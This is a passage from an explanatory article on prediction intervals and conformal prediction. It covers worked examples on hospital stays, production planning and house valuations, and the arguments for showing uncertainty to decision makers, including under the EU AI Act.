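# Prediction intervals as a way to show decision makers how uncertain algorithmic recommendations are

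## What a prediction interval says and how it is computed

A prediction interval is a range of values that should contain the outcome of one new case with a stated probability, such as 90%. Algorithms that advise people usually give only a single number. For example, a hospital system might predict that a newly admitted patient will stay 6 days, and the bed manager plans for six days. If the system showed "6 days, 90% interval 3.6 to 8.4 days", the best guess would be the same, but the manager would also know how far off it might be. Over many patients, about nine in ten should go home within the interval shown for them.

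The "6 days" alone is a point prediction, a single value with no indication of its possible error. The interval's width is the distance between its ends, here 4.8 days. Coverage is the share of cases in which the interval contains the actual outcome, so a procedure for making 90% intervals works as intended if its coverage is 90% or slightly more. Coverage describes how a procedure performs over many cases, and it is harder to say what it implies for a single patient.

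When the outcome is a category, the counterpart of a prediction interval is a prediction set, a list of labels that should contain the true one with a given probability. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a patient who has one of four diseases, A to D. A basic classifier outputs B. A probabilistic one outputs B with probability 75%, which is useful if the 75% is accurate. A set predictor outputs {B, D} at the 95% level, so the doctor can order tests that distinguish B from D.

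An interval can be wide for two reasons. The first is data uncertainty (also called aleatoric), which is variation in outcomes that more examples of the same kind would not remove. For example, two patients with identical records may leave on different days because one has a daughter with a car and the other is waiting for a nursing-home place. The second is knowledge uncertainty (also called epistemic), which is error from too few similar examples or an inadequate model. A hospital that has seen four cases of a rare infection has a lot of this uncertainty. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in *CLAPS* that noisy outcomes and thin training data can call for different actions: collecting more data, sending the case to a human reviewer, or deciding more cautiously.

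The border between data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty depends on the chosen features and class of models, according to the survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019). If "has someone at home" is added to the patient record, some of the data uncertainty becomes a pattern that a model can learn, though fitting the richer record also takes more examples. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some knowledge uncertainty remains however much data is collected from the setting where the model is used, and that only data from elsewhere can reduce it. For example, staff on a ward where every patient gets the same drug could record patients for decades without learning how long patients would stay without it.

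### The average patient and the next patient

The prediction interval has a better-known relative, the confidence interval, which is a range for a fixed quantity such as a population average. Readers often confuse the two, and the arithmetic shows how much the confusion can matter. Suppose an analyst has n past outcomes with mean ȳ and standard deviation s, and the outcomes follow a bell curve. For a reasonably large n, the two 95% intervals are:

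confidence interval for the mean: ȳ ± 1.96 × s × √(1/n)

prediction interval for the next case: ȳ ± 1.96 × s × √(1 + 1/n)

With 400 observations and a standard deviation of 10, the confidence interval is about ±1 and the prediction interval about ±19.6. With 40,000 observations, the confidence interval shrinks to ±0.1, but the prediction interval is still ±19.6. This is because the prediction interval's width is proportional to √(1 + 1/n). The 1/n term represents knowledge uncertainty about where the mean lies, which goes to zero as n grows. The 1 represents data uncertainty, the scatter of individual cases around the mean, which more data does not reduce.

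The classical regression formula carries the same idea over to predictions that depend on a feature, such as the patient's age. The analyst fits a straight line to n past cases. Let s now stand for the typical distance of outcomes from the line, x̄ for the average age, and x₀ for the age of the new patient, whose predicted outcome is ŷ₀. The prediction interval is:

ŷ₀ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

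The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and is close to 1.96 for a 95% interval on a large sample. Without the leading 1, the formula gives the confidence interval for the average outcome at age x₀. The last term grows as the new patient's age gets further from the average in the data, so it too is part of knowledge uncertainty. With n still at 400 and s at 10, moving from a patient of average age to one three standard deviations away widens the confidence interval from ±1 to ±3.1, but the prediction interval only from ±19.6 to ±19.8.

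All of this assumes a straight-line relation and scatter that is bell-shaped and equally large everywhere. Hospital stays badly violate these assumptions. Amiri Shahbazi, Baheri and Azadeh-Fard (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data*, studied 61,538 admissions to 3,793 US hospitals. The median stay was 3 days, but a long tail of slow recoveries raised the mean to 4.9 days and the standard deviation to 7.1. With those figures, the bell-curve formula gives a 95% interval for the next patient of about −9 to 19 days.

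The same study appears to use a confidence interval as a prediction interval. A Bayesian model in the study produced 95% intervals that were on average only 0.75 days wide and contained the actual stay 14.1% of the time. The estimated standard deviation of its predictions was about 0.19 days, while the root-mean-square error of its point predictions was about six days. Intervals that narrow can hardly include the variation from patient to patient. Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues conclude instead that even a good uncertainty model needs a separate step to secure coverage, but the numbers are about what one would expect from a range for the average patient.

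### Quantile regression

Quantile regression estimates the two ends of the interval directly, without assuming a bell curve. For patients with a given record, the 95th percentile of stay is the number of days within which 95% of them go home. To produce a 90% interval, quantile regression fits one model to the 5th percentile and another to the 95th, and their predictions are the ends of the interval. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett published the technique in 1978, and it now works with random forests and neural networks as well as linear models.

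What makes it work is the loss function, the measure of error that training drives down. Ordinary regression minimises squared error, which leads to the mean. Quantile regression minimises the pinball loss. For a target quantile τ, a prediction q and an outcome y:

loss = τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) otherwise

When τ is 0.95, each day a stay runs past the prediction adds 0.95 to the loss, and each day it falls short adds 0.05. Raising the prediction slightly therefore lowers the loss by 0.95 per day for every patient above it and raises the loss by 0.05 per day for every patient below it. The two effects balance when nineteen patients lie below the prediction for each one above, which is the 95th percentile.

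Because the ends move separately, the interval can reach further up than down, which suits hospital stays, and it can be narrow for one patient and wide for another. The drawback is that the fitted percentiles are only estimates. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, tested the technique on eleven standard datasets with a target of 90%, and the neural-network version fell slightly short, covering 88.5% on average. They also cite earlier work in which such networks, with a target of 95%, covered well below 50% under some training settings. A user who sees only the finished interval cannot tell whether its coverage is close to the target or far below it.

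### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead measures how wrong the model has been on cases not used to train it, and builds the interval from those errors. It guarantees marginal coverage, meaning coverage averaged over all cases. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed the method from the 1990s on. Its original form refits the model for every candidate outcome of every new case, which is slow. The split version fits the model once and is simple enough to do by hand.

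1. Divide the past patients into a training group and a calibration group. Fit the model on the training group only.
2. Use the model to predict the stay of each calibration patient, and note the absolute error, that is, the number of days by which the prediction missed in either direction. Suppose there are 99 such patients.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Say it is 2.4 days.
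4. For the new patient, whose predicted stay is 6 days, report 6 ± 2.4, or 3.6 to 8.4 days.

*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016) gives the general rule, which is to take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the share of misses the user will accept. Here n is 99 and α is 0.1, so the position is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.

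The guarantee follows from how the errors rank. Once the new patient goes home, her error is known and can be ranked with the other 99. If she differs from the calibration patients only in having come last, her error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that it is among the 90 smallest is 90 in 100. If it is, it is no larger than 2.4 days, and her stay fell inside the interval. The rule includes the "+ 1" because the new patient's error is ranked too.

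Lei and colleagues also proved that, as long as no two errors tie, coverage cannot exceed the target by more than 1/(n + 1), which is one percentage point here. The method therefore does not achieve its guarantee by being overcautious on average. With very few calibration cases, the rule cannot produce a finite interval. For example, with eight cases and a 90% target, it requires the ninth-smallest error, which does not exist, so only an infinite interval keeps the guarantee.

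Every place in the line is equally likely if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution stays the same however they are reordered. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, and so do draws without replacement from a finite list, such as a random sample of last year's admissions. The condition requires nothing of the model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that the guarantee holds even if the model fits extremely badly and the sample is small. A bad model makes large errors on the calibration cases, which makes the interval wide.

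Step 1 matters because training fits a model to the outcomes in the training data, which makes its errors there smaller than its errors on new data. Lei and colleagues write that intervals built from training errors can "grossly undercover". A large neural network's training errors can be nearly zero, and intervals built from them would have almost no width.

Exchangeability fails if, for example, the hospital starts sending patients home earlier after the calibration period. The new errors then come from a different mix than the old ones, and the argument about places in the line no longer holds. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, call such shifts over time an obvious concern in practice. Exchangeability can also fail because patients in the same hospital share its habits. In the US admissions data, differences between hospitals accounted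 for 12.5% of the variance in stays and differences between regions for 40.8%. Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues still calibrated on all hospitals together, accepting that they had no formal guarantee, and measured coverage of 95.0% against a target of 95%. This is somewhat reassuring, but their test patients came from the same pool of admissions as their calibration patients, so the result provides little evidence about coverage at a hospital that joins later.

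The same method works for categories, but the error must be defined differently. It is often defined as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label. If the 90th-smallest of 99 such errors is 0.8, the prediction set for a new patient contains every disease to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.2. If the model assigns 0.55 to B, 0.30 to D, 0.10 to A and 0.05 to C, the set is {B, D}.

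### Making the width follow the difficulty

The weakness of the simple version is that it calculates one margin from all the calibration errors, so every patient gets the same ±2.4 days, whether she is in for a routine hip replacement or has several failing organs. That would be fine if errors were equally spread for all patients. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) observes that the method implicitly assumes this equal spread. In the US data, the simple intervals were all about 16.3 days wide. Their overall coverage was correct, but coverage was only 81.7% in the fifth of cases with the highest estimated uncertainty.

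Scaling the errors is one remedy. A second model, fitted on the training group, estimates the likely size of the error from a patient's record. Suppose it gives 1 day for routine patients and 3 days for complicated ones. The analyst divides each calibration error by the estimate for that patient, sorts the ratios, and takes the 90th. If that ratio is 2, a routine patient with a predicted stay of 6 days gets 6 ± 2, and a complicated patient with the same prediction gets 6 ± 6. The rank argument applies to the ratios as it did to the raw errors, so the guarantee still holds. But how well the widths match the difficulty of each case depends on the second model. It has to learn from training errors, which are smaller than the errors on new patients. Romano and colleagues regard this as the basic flaw of scaling, worst for neural networks that fit their training data almost perfectly.

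Their own remedy, conformalized quantile regression, or CQR, begins with the two fitted percentiles and uses the calibration cases to correct them. For each calibration patient the analyst computes how far the actual stay fell outside the range between the percentiles. The figure is positive for a stay outside the range and negative for one inside it:

score = the larger of (lower end − y) and (y − upper end)

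The next step, as usual, is to sort the scores and take the 90th of 99. Suppose this score is 0.5 days and the fitted percentiles for the new patient are 4.0 and 9.5 days. Both ends move outwards by half a day, so the interval is 3.5 to 10.0 days. If the 90th score is negative, the fitted range was too wide and both ends move inwards.

The results below for the neural-network versions of these methods are averages over the eleven datasets and twenty random divisions of each. The target coverage was 90%, and the widths are in multiples of the average size of the outcome.

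| Method | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, one width for all cases | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Split conformal, scaled errors | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| Quantile regression alone | 1.49 | 88.51% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.05% |

CQR intervals were about a third narrower than constant-width intervals at the same coverage. Surprisingly, they were also narrower than those from quantile regression alone, which had more training data. Romano and colleagues suggest a few possible reasons, including that the calibration step can shrink intervals that are too wide and that it allows the underlying percentiles to be tuned.

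Results on hospital stays are more modest. Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues scaled the errors by the uncertainty estimates of their Bayesian model. The average interval narrowed from 16.3 days to 16.0. It was 13.2 days for the fifth of patients with the lowest estimated uncertainty and 17.0 for the fifth with the highest. Coverage in the highest-uncertainty group rose to 90.9%, still short of 95%. Even the lowest-uncertainty group got a range of almost two weeks, in a population whose median stay is three days. Some of that range lies below zero and can be cut off without losing coverage, since no stay is negative. The remaining width is reasonable, because the model's 18 features give little information about when a patient will leave.

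*In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) used data on stays in Swiss intensive-care units to compare conformalized quantile regression (CQR) with methods designed to maintain their coverage across different input values. CQR's intervals scored almost the same as those of the other methods, even though CQR does not guarantee that its coverage holds across input values.

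### Scoring an interval

High coverage is easy to achieve by making intervals very wide or prediction sets very large. An interval from 0 to 1,000 days will contain practically every hospital stay, and a prediction set that lists all four diseases always contains the right one. Bellotti and Zhao note that a set with a 100% confidence level must contain every possible value, "which is not any use". Evaluations therefore usually report coverage and average width together. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the prevailing standard as the smallest width that still meets the coverage target.

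Even together, coverage and average width can mislead. Suppose that nine patients in ten are routine and always leave within a day of the prediction, while the tenth is complicated, with errors that average 7.5 days and never exceed 15. A procedure that gives routine patients an interval of ±1 day and complicated patients an interval of zero width has 90% coverage and an average width of 1.8 days. Both figures look excellent, but the procedure presents its predictions as exact for the patients whose predictions are least accurate.

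The interval score combines the two measures in a way that exposes this. For an interval from l to u, with an accepted miss rate α and an outcome y, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give it as:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) if y is below l, or + (2/α) × (y − u) if y is above u

Lower is better. An interval that contains the outcome scores its own width. One that misses pays an extra charge in proportion to the distance of the miss, and for a 90% interval the charge is 20 per day. Here are three intervals for the patient with a predicted stay of 6 days:

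| Interval | Score if she stays 7 days | Score if she stays 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 to 6.5 days | 11.0 | 71.0 |
| 3.6 to 8.4 days | 4.8 | 36.8 |
| 0 to 60 days | 60.0 | 60.0 |

The rate of 20 gives the best average score to the interval that leaves 5% of outcomes on each side. Moving the upper end out by a tenth of a day adds 0.1 to every patient's score and takes 2 off the score of each patient who stays longer than that. This improves the average score as long as more than one patient in twenty lies beyond the upper end, and the same is true of the lower end. A forecaster therefore has nothing to gain by reporting a range wider or narrower than she believes. Statisticians call such a score "proper".

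The procedure that gave complicated patients no width has an average score of 16.8, which is 1.8 for width plus 0.1 × 20 × 7.5 for misses. Giving those patients ±15 days raises the average width to 4.8 days but removes the penalty for misses, so the score falls to 4.8. Very wide intervals also scored much better by this measure on real patients in the US hospital data, where the 16-day scaled intervals got 35.5 and the 0.75-day Bayesian ones got 95.0.

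The interval score was used on a large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of deaths and hospital admissions for the United States, asked each team for a median and eleven intervals, from the 10% to the 98% level, and compared the teams by a weighted average of their interval scores. To defend a penalty that grows with distance, Bracher and colleagues imagine two forecasts of hospital beds for a day when 190 are needed. One forecast's pessimistic scenario was 128 beds and the other's was 118. Both were far too low, but a hospital that prepared for 128 was better off, and the weighted score ranks that forecast first. They add that the choice of score should depend on the consequences of different errors. The penalty of 20 per day follows from the 90% level alone, and a ward where one overlong stay cancels an operation may have good reason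 to weight its misses differently.

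## The case for showing decision makers the interval

Advocates of showing intervals argue that judges, doctors and managers are responsible for decisions that rest on an algorithm's advice, and can hardly take that responsibility without knowing how wrong the advice may be. They also argue that a point prediction often lacks information needed to make the best decision, even when it is the best prediction anyone could make.

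### What the person responsible should know

In 2019 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, civil society groups and research labs, applied the argument from responsibility to American criminal courts. Several jurisdictions had begun to require statistical tools that score a defendant's risk of missing a court date or committing another crime, and a California bill would mandate them for deciding whom to detain before trial. The Partnership's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* sets out ten requirements for such tools and calls them largely unfulfilled.

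The Partnership on AI's fifth requirement, *Tools should produce confidence estimates for their predictions*, uses the example of a defendant whom a tool rates "high risk". If the label corresponds to a 60% probability of reoffending and the tool is calibrated, about 60% of defendants with this label do reoffend. But the judge still cannot tell whether the evidence puts this defendant's probability between 55% and 65% or only between 30% and 90%. The Partnership argues that reading the label as a 60% risk is far more reasonable when the range is narrow. It concludes that courts should not use a tool unless it provides good measures of certainty, "both in general and for specific individuals".

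A prediction interval can be wide for several reasons. A tool fitted to a small sample would give different predictions if its makers had collected other cases, and they can estimate this effect by refitting the tool on many resampled versions of the data. The tool might then report that a defendant's chance of reoffending is 80% likely to lie between 20% and 50%. Different corrections for unfairness also produce different predictions, and the spread of those predictions could be used to set upper and lower bounds. The hardest problem is bad data, such as arrest records used in place of records of actual crimes. Resampling cannot reveal this problem because every resample has the same fault.

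These are all ranges around a probability, so they are closer to confidence intervals than to prediction intervals. They are also less directly useful than the example suggests. If the best estimate is 60% in both cases, about 60 in 100 such defendants will reoffend whether the range is narrow or wide. A judge who had to decide immediately, with no other information, would have no obvious reason to treat the two cases differently. The range matters because judges can also ask for more evidence, or decline to detain someone on an estimate based on so little. The Partnership on AI opposed any automatic detention based on a tool's score without an individual hearing.

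Courts had already tried a cheaper remedy, the written warning. In Wisconsin v. Loomis (2016), the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, at sentencing, though not as the decisive factor. It also ordered that every presentence report with a COMPAS score include four cautions about accuracy:

- The company treats its method as proprietary, so the court cannot learn how the tool weighs factors or determines scores.
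- The tool compares defendants to a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Some studies had raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool needs constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

Under its third requirement, *Tools must not conflate multiple distinct predictions*, the Partnership on AI calls the warnings at the start of COMPAS reports an important first step but "still insufficient". Judges who see the same lengthy text in each report may stop noticing it, and the text does not make clear how they should interpret the tool's limits. Because the warnings are identical for every defendant, a judge who takes them seriously can only discount all COMPAS scores equally, even though some rest on far more evidence than others.

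The same reasoning applies outside the courts. Most research on algorithmic transparency had focused on explaining why a model gave a particular output. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) argues that users also need to know how uncertain the output is, because understanding a model's behaviour may not be enough to judge whether it is wrong. Its main example is a tool for diagnosing breast cancer. Older women get the disease more often, so the training data may include few younger patients, and the tool may make more errors on them. A doctor who trusts every output equally will rely too much on the bad ones and too little on the good ones. If the tool reports its uncertainty, the doctor can treat its output on a 30-year-old with more caution, and the developers can see which data to collect.

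There is some evidence that recommendations shown without their uncertainty mislead experts. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends training users and showing them how confident the system is in each prediction. The finding supports the need for a remedy, but it doesn't establish that showing confidence works.

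Bhatt and colleagues warn that showing users badly calibrated uncertainty estimates gives them false information, and that even good estimates can backfire. For many healthy patients, a 95% interval for cancer stage might extend to early-stage disease, and doctors who kept seeing this might decide that the tool was useless and always override it. A narrower range that covers the middle half of the possibilities might serve them better. They write that the aim is appropriate trust, which may mean less trust. They also thought that how people perceive displays of uncertainty about continuous quantities, such as error bars, was poorly understood, so in 2020 their argument went well beyond the evidence.

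Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues make a more demanding case for medicine in *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (2023). They object that developers usually optimise accuracy over a whole population. When a patient asks her doctor "Are you sure?", a tool that is accurate on average cannot reliably show how certain her own diagnosis is. They propose that tools use conformal prediction to output a prediction set, at a confidence level the doctor chooses. For a patient with a headache, this would be a list of possible causes instead of the single answer "migraine". A short list would give the doctor some confidence, and a long one would suggest further tests. Developers could also give more weight to serious conditions, so that the list included them even when they were unlikely.

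Banerji and colleagues describe the result as a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual, but the method guarantees only marginal coverage, which is an average across patients. In one of their examples, COVID-19 changed the relationships between clinical measurements, and automated sepsis alerts produced so many false alarms that some hospitals switched them off. A shortlist calibrated on patients from before the pandemic would also have lost its guarantee, because the new patients were no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

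Later work has mostly repeated and widened the demand. *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (2025), which shares several authors with the 2023 article, extends it to defence and banking. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025) recommends uncertainty intervals around the risks that clinical models estimate, because many developers fit their models to too little data. But it adds that doctors should not always pass this uncertainty on to patients. The argument from responsibility is strongest for the professional who has to justify the decision, and not everyone the decision affects will necessarily benefit from seeing the range.

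### What the best decision depends on

The argument that intervals are useful applies even to a decision maker who doesn't have to justify decisions to anyone. Suppose a factory must decide how many units to make next week, and forecast demand is 100 units. Each missing unit costs €2 in lost profit, and each surplus unit costs €1. The factory should make more than 100 units, because a shortage costs more than a surplus of the same size.

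To find out how much more, consider one extra unit at a time. The extra unit saves €2 if demand turns out to be higher than the planned output, and wastes €1 if it does not. It is therefore worth making as long as:

2 × P(demand above output) > 1 × P(demand at or below output)

The two sides balance when demand has a one-third chance of exceeding output. The best output is therefore the two-thirds quantile, the quantity that demand stays within two times out of three. For any pair of costs, the rule is:

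best quantile = cost of a missing unit / (cost of a missing unit + cost of a surplus unit)

Quantile regression rests on the same balance. The factory's costs are exactly three times the pinball loss with τ = 2/3.

The distance between this quantile and the forecast depends on the spread of the errors, which the forecast alone does not show. If the errors follow a bell curve, the two-thirds quantile is 0.43 standard deviations above the forecast, and the upper end of an 80% interval is 1.28 standard deviations above it. The best output is therefore about a third of the way from the forecast to the upper end. Here are two products with the same forecast:

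| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 100 | 100 |
| 80% interval | 74 to 126 | 49 to 151 |
| Best output | about 109 | about 117 |
| Expected cost of making 100 | €24.3 | €47.6 |
| Expected cost of making the best output | €22.1 | €43.4 |

A planner who saw only the forecasts would have no reason to make more of product B than of product A. But the gain from the intervals is modest here. Choosing the best output instead of 100 reduces the expected cost by 9%, and much of that reduction comes from knowing the costs. If the planner made 109 units of both products, product B's expected cost would be €44.4, only €1 more than the minimum.

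The interval matters more when the costs of missing and leftover units are further apart. If a missing unit costs €9, the best output is the 90th percentile, the upper end of the 80% interval, which is 126 units of product A and 151 of product B. Making only 126 units of B would now cost about €87 on average, a quarter more than the €70 at the best output. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, gives a similar example. A baker makes bagels for 10 cents each, sells them for $1.50 and gives away the leftovers. Daily demand averages 500 with a standard deviation of 80. The rule sets output at the 93rd percentile of demand, which is 618 bagels. By the same calculation as in the table, the baker's expected loss falls from about $48 a day at 500 bagels to about $16 at 618.

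The same principle applies to choices between categories. In the general form given by Bhatt and colleagues, the decision maker chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, which is calculated by multiplying the action's loss under each outcome by that outcome's probability and adding the results. In their cancer example, missing a case is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If the probability of cancer is p, reporting "healthy" has an expected loss of 100p and reporting "cancer" has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the tool should report cancer once p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. A tool that gave only the more likely diagnosis would report "healthy" for every patient whose probability of cancer was below 50%.

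*Choice under uncertainty* answers two practical objections that business users raise to intervals. The first is that a range is no help to someone who must load a container with a definite number of goods. According to the chapter, a forecast is an input to the decision, and the number to load also depends on the costs. The second objection is that a 95% interval is often so wide that it means almost nothing. But outcomes near the middle are more likely than those near the ends, and a chart can show this by shading an 80% band inside the 95% one. The chapter also notes that if forecasters leave out the uncertainty, planners will either ignore it or estimate it themselves, usually too low. Calculated intervals are often too narrow as well.

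The interval is worth showing when only the person deciding knows the costs, or when the costs change from week to week. For example, a planner may hear that a large customer will leave if one more order arrives late. If the costs were fixed and the programmers knew them, the factory's software could do the arithmetic and display "make 117", which would be simpler than any interval, and quantile regression could estimate the quantity directly. Even when the interval is worth showing, the planner can find the two-thirds quantile from an 80% interval only if she knows or assumes the shape of the distribution between its ends. The calculation gives the most that a careful planner could gain, and people may gain much less. Paul Goodwin and colleagues investigated this in a production-planning experiment.

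### Why accuracy figures and explanations are not enough

Suppliers of predictive tools often publish an overall accuracy figure, and some also explain individual outputs. A prediction interval shows the user how far off a particular prediction is likely to be, which neither of these does. House valuations are a useful example because millions of people look at them and the eventual sale price shows the error.

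The property site Zillow publishes an automated valuation, the Zestimate, for most US homes, along with a median error rate. Zillow's *5 Helpful Tips for Talking With Clients About the Zestimate* explains the rate using the example of all the homes in Seattle lined up from the most accurate estimate to the least. A median error of 7% means that the estimate for the home in the middle is 7% away from its sale price. According to The Close's *Zillow Estimates Guide*, the national figures are 1.94% for homes on the market and 7.06% for the rest. If a home that is not for sale is valued at $500,000, about half of such estimates are within roughly $35,000 of the sale price and half are further off. The owner cannot tell which half her estimate is in. The published error rate is the same for a standard house on a street with ten recent sales and for a converted barn with no comparable building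 in the county.

Medical researchers make the same distinction. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (2022) observes that global performance measures are essential for judging a model's likely effect on a large population but don't show how confident to be in individual predictions. *Tackling prediction uncertainty in machine learning for healthcare* (Chua, Kim and colleagues, 2023) concludes that users need both kinds of information. An overall figure helps a hospital decide whether to buy a tool, but a doctor using the tool needs to know which predictions to doubt.

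An explanation gives the owner different information from an interval. Suppose she learns that the model added $40,000 for a third bedroom. She now knows part of how it arrived at $500,000, but not whether the house might sell for $420,000. If the house has only two bedrooms, though, she can spot the mistake from the explanation but not from the interval. This is presumably why advocates of showing uncertainty rarely want it to replace explanations. The Partnership on AI lists interpretable predictions and confidence estimates as separate requirements, and the EDPS asks for both confidence scores and a clear rationale.

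HouseCanary, a US property-data company, also gives users a value range with each automated house valuation. HouseCanary's *When generating an automated valuation for a property, how are Confidence Scores* states that the range should contain the later sale price about 68% of the time, for sales between unrelated parties. The company calculates the range from a forecast standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.12 for a home valued at $500,000, the range is about $440,000 to $560,000, and nearly one sale in three should fall outside it. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range would run from about $401,000 to $599,000.

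HouseCanary also converts the standard deviation to a "confidence score" by subtracting it from 1, so this home gets 88% and the label "high confidence". A user could easily read the 88% as the chance that the price will fall within the range, which is actually 68%. Zillow also shows a range. *What is a Zestimate?* describes it as the prices for which the home could reasonably sell, but gives no percentage. Without one, a buyer cannot tell how unusual a price outside the range would be, or check whether prices fall within Zillow's ranges as often as they should.

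### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes duties of this kind for systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 13*, as amended in July 2026, requires such a system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, must supply instructions that give:

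- the level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, that deployers can expect from the provider's tests
- any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy
- when appropriate, performance for the specific people or groups on whom deployers will use the system
- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically.

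Neither article mentions prediction intervals or requires any measure of uncertainty for an individual case. The duty to report accuracy mainly covers overall performance, so a provider could probably comply by stating an average error and explaining how to read the output. An interval would be one good way to help overseers interpret an output correctly, but the articles don't prescribe a method. The law therefore requires less than the Partnership on AI asked for in 2019.

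Technical standards could settle some of the details, because systems that conform to official European standards are presumed to comply with the Act. But the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, mentions a draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that was still in development in December 2025.

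In 2026, partly because of this delay, EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems. As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

### Whether disclosure shifts the blame

A sceptic may suspect that showing the interval mainly protects the supplier and the hospital from blame. Suppose the bed manager sees "6 days, 90% interval 3.6 to 8.4 days", plans for six, and has no bed free when the patient stays for eight. If the system had shown only "6 days", she could have blamed its advice. Now the supplier and the hospital can both say they warned her, even though they gave her no spare bed to cover a longer stay.

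The concern is realistic, because people who nominally oversee an algorithm often have little power over it. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. It also describes the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to standardise grades in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no authority to change how the algorithm was applied.

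Advocates of disclosure reply that the duty falls first on those who build, buy and deploy the system. The Partnership on AI made confidence estimates a condition of using a risk tool, so a court that buys a tool without them is already at fault, whatever the judge does later. The Partnership's wider report also recommends training in how to interpret uncertainty, independent review of the tools and continuing audits. The EDPS states that adding a human to the process should not deflect accountability. It wants systems to alert an operator when a case is beyond the system's competence, and to hand over control where necessary. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, it wants the organisation to apply the same safeguards as if the system were deciding alone.

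The AI Act meets this standard only in part. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) finds that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can make an overseer aware that people tend to follow a system's recommendations, but it cannot give the overseer more time per case.

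Users can also check an interval with a stated coverage, which they could not do with the Loomis warnings, because a caution that scores may be inaccurate is consistent with any record of errors. If a supplier promises 90% intervals and only 70% of a year's patients go home within theirs, the hospital can prove from its own discharge records that the intervals fell short. The supplier can then be blamed as well as the manager. This helps her less on the day, however. If she has no spare beds and no say over admissions, the objection stands, because the interval shows her a risk she cannot reduce.

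## The case for a different signal: probabilities, coarser advice or fewer options

Some researchers agree that users need protection from an algorithm's errors but doubt that an interval is the best way to provide it. Some would show probabilities, which give more information than an interval. Others would show less, such as a plain yes or no. A third group would have the system limit what it offers users when it is uncertain, for example by removing unlikely options or withholding its least certain predictions.

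### What an interval leaves out

Suppose a used-car trader's valuation tool predicts a price of $20,000 for each of two cars, with a 90% interval of $16,500 to $23,500 for both. The first car will most likely sell for close to $20,000. The second has an even chance of having a gearbox fault. It will sell for about $17,000 with the fault and about $23,000 without it, so it will almost certainly not sell for $20,000.

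The trader borrows $18,200 to buy a car, and the resale price has to cover the loan. If the errors for the first car follow a bell curve, the chance that it sells for less than $18,200 is about 20%. For the second car, it is about 50%. The interval is correct for both cars but doesn't show the difference that matters most to her.

The framework of Hullman and colleagues can put a value on this difference. It describes a decision in four parts:

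- the state, which is the unknown fact (here, whether the resale price covers the loan)
- the possible actions (buy the car or leave it)
- the loss from each action in each state
- the signal, meaning whatever information the user has when she decides.

An ideal user knows how often each signal goes with each state, and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. The value of a signal is the amount by which it reduces this user's expected loss:

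value of a signal = expected loss without it − expected loss with it

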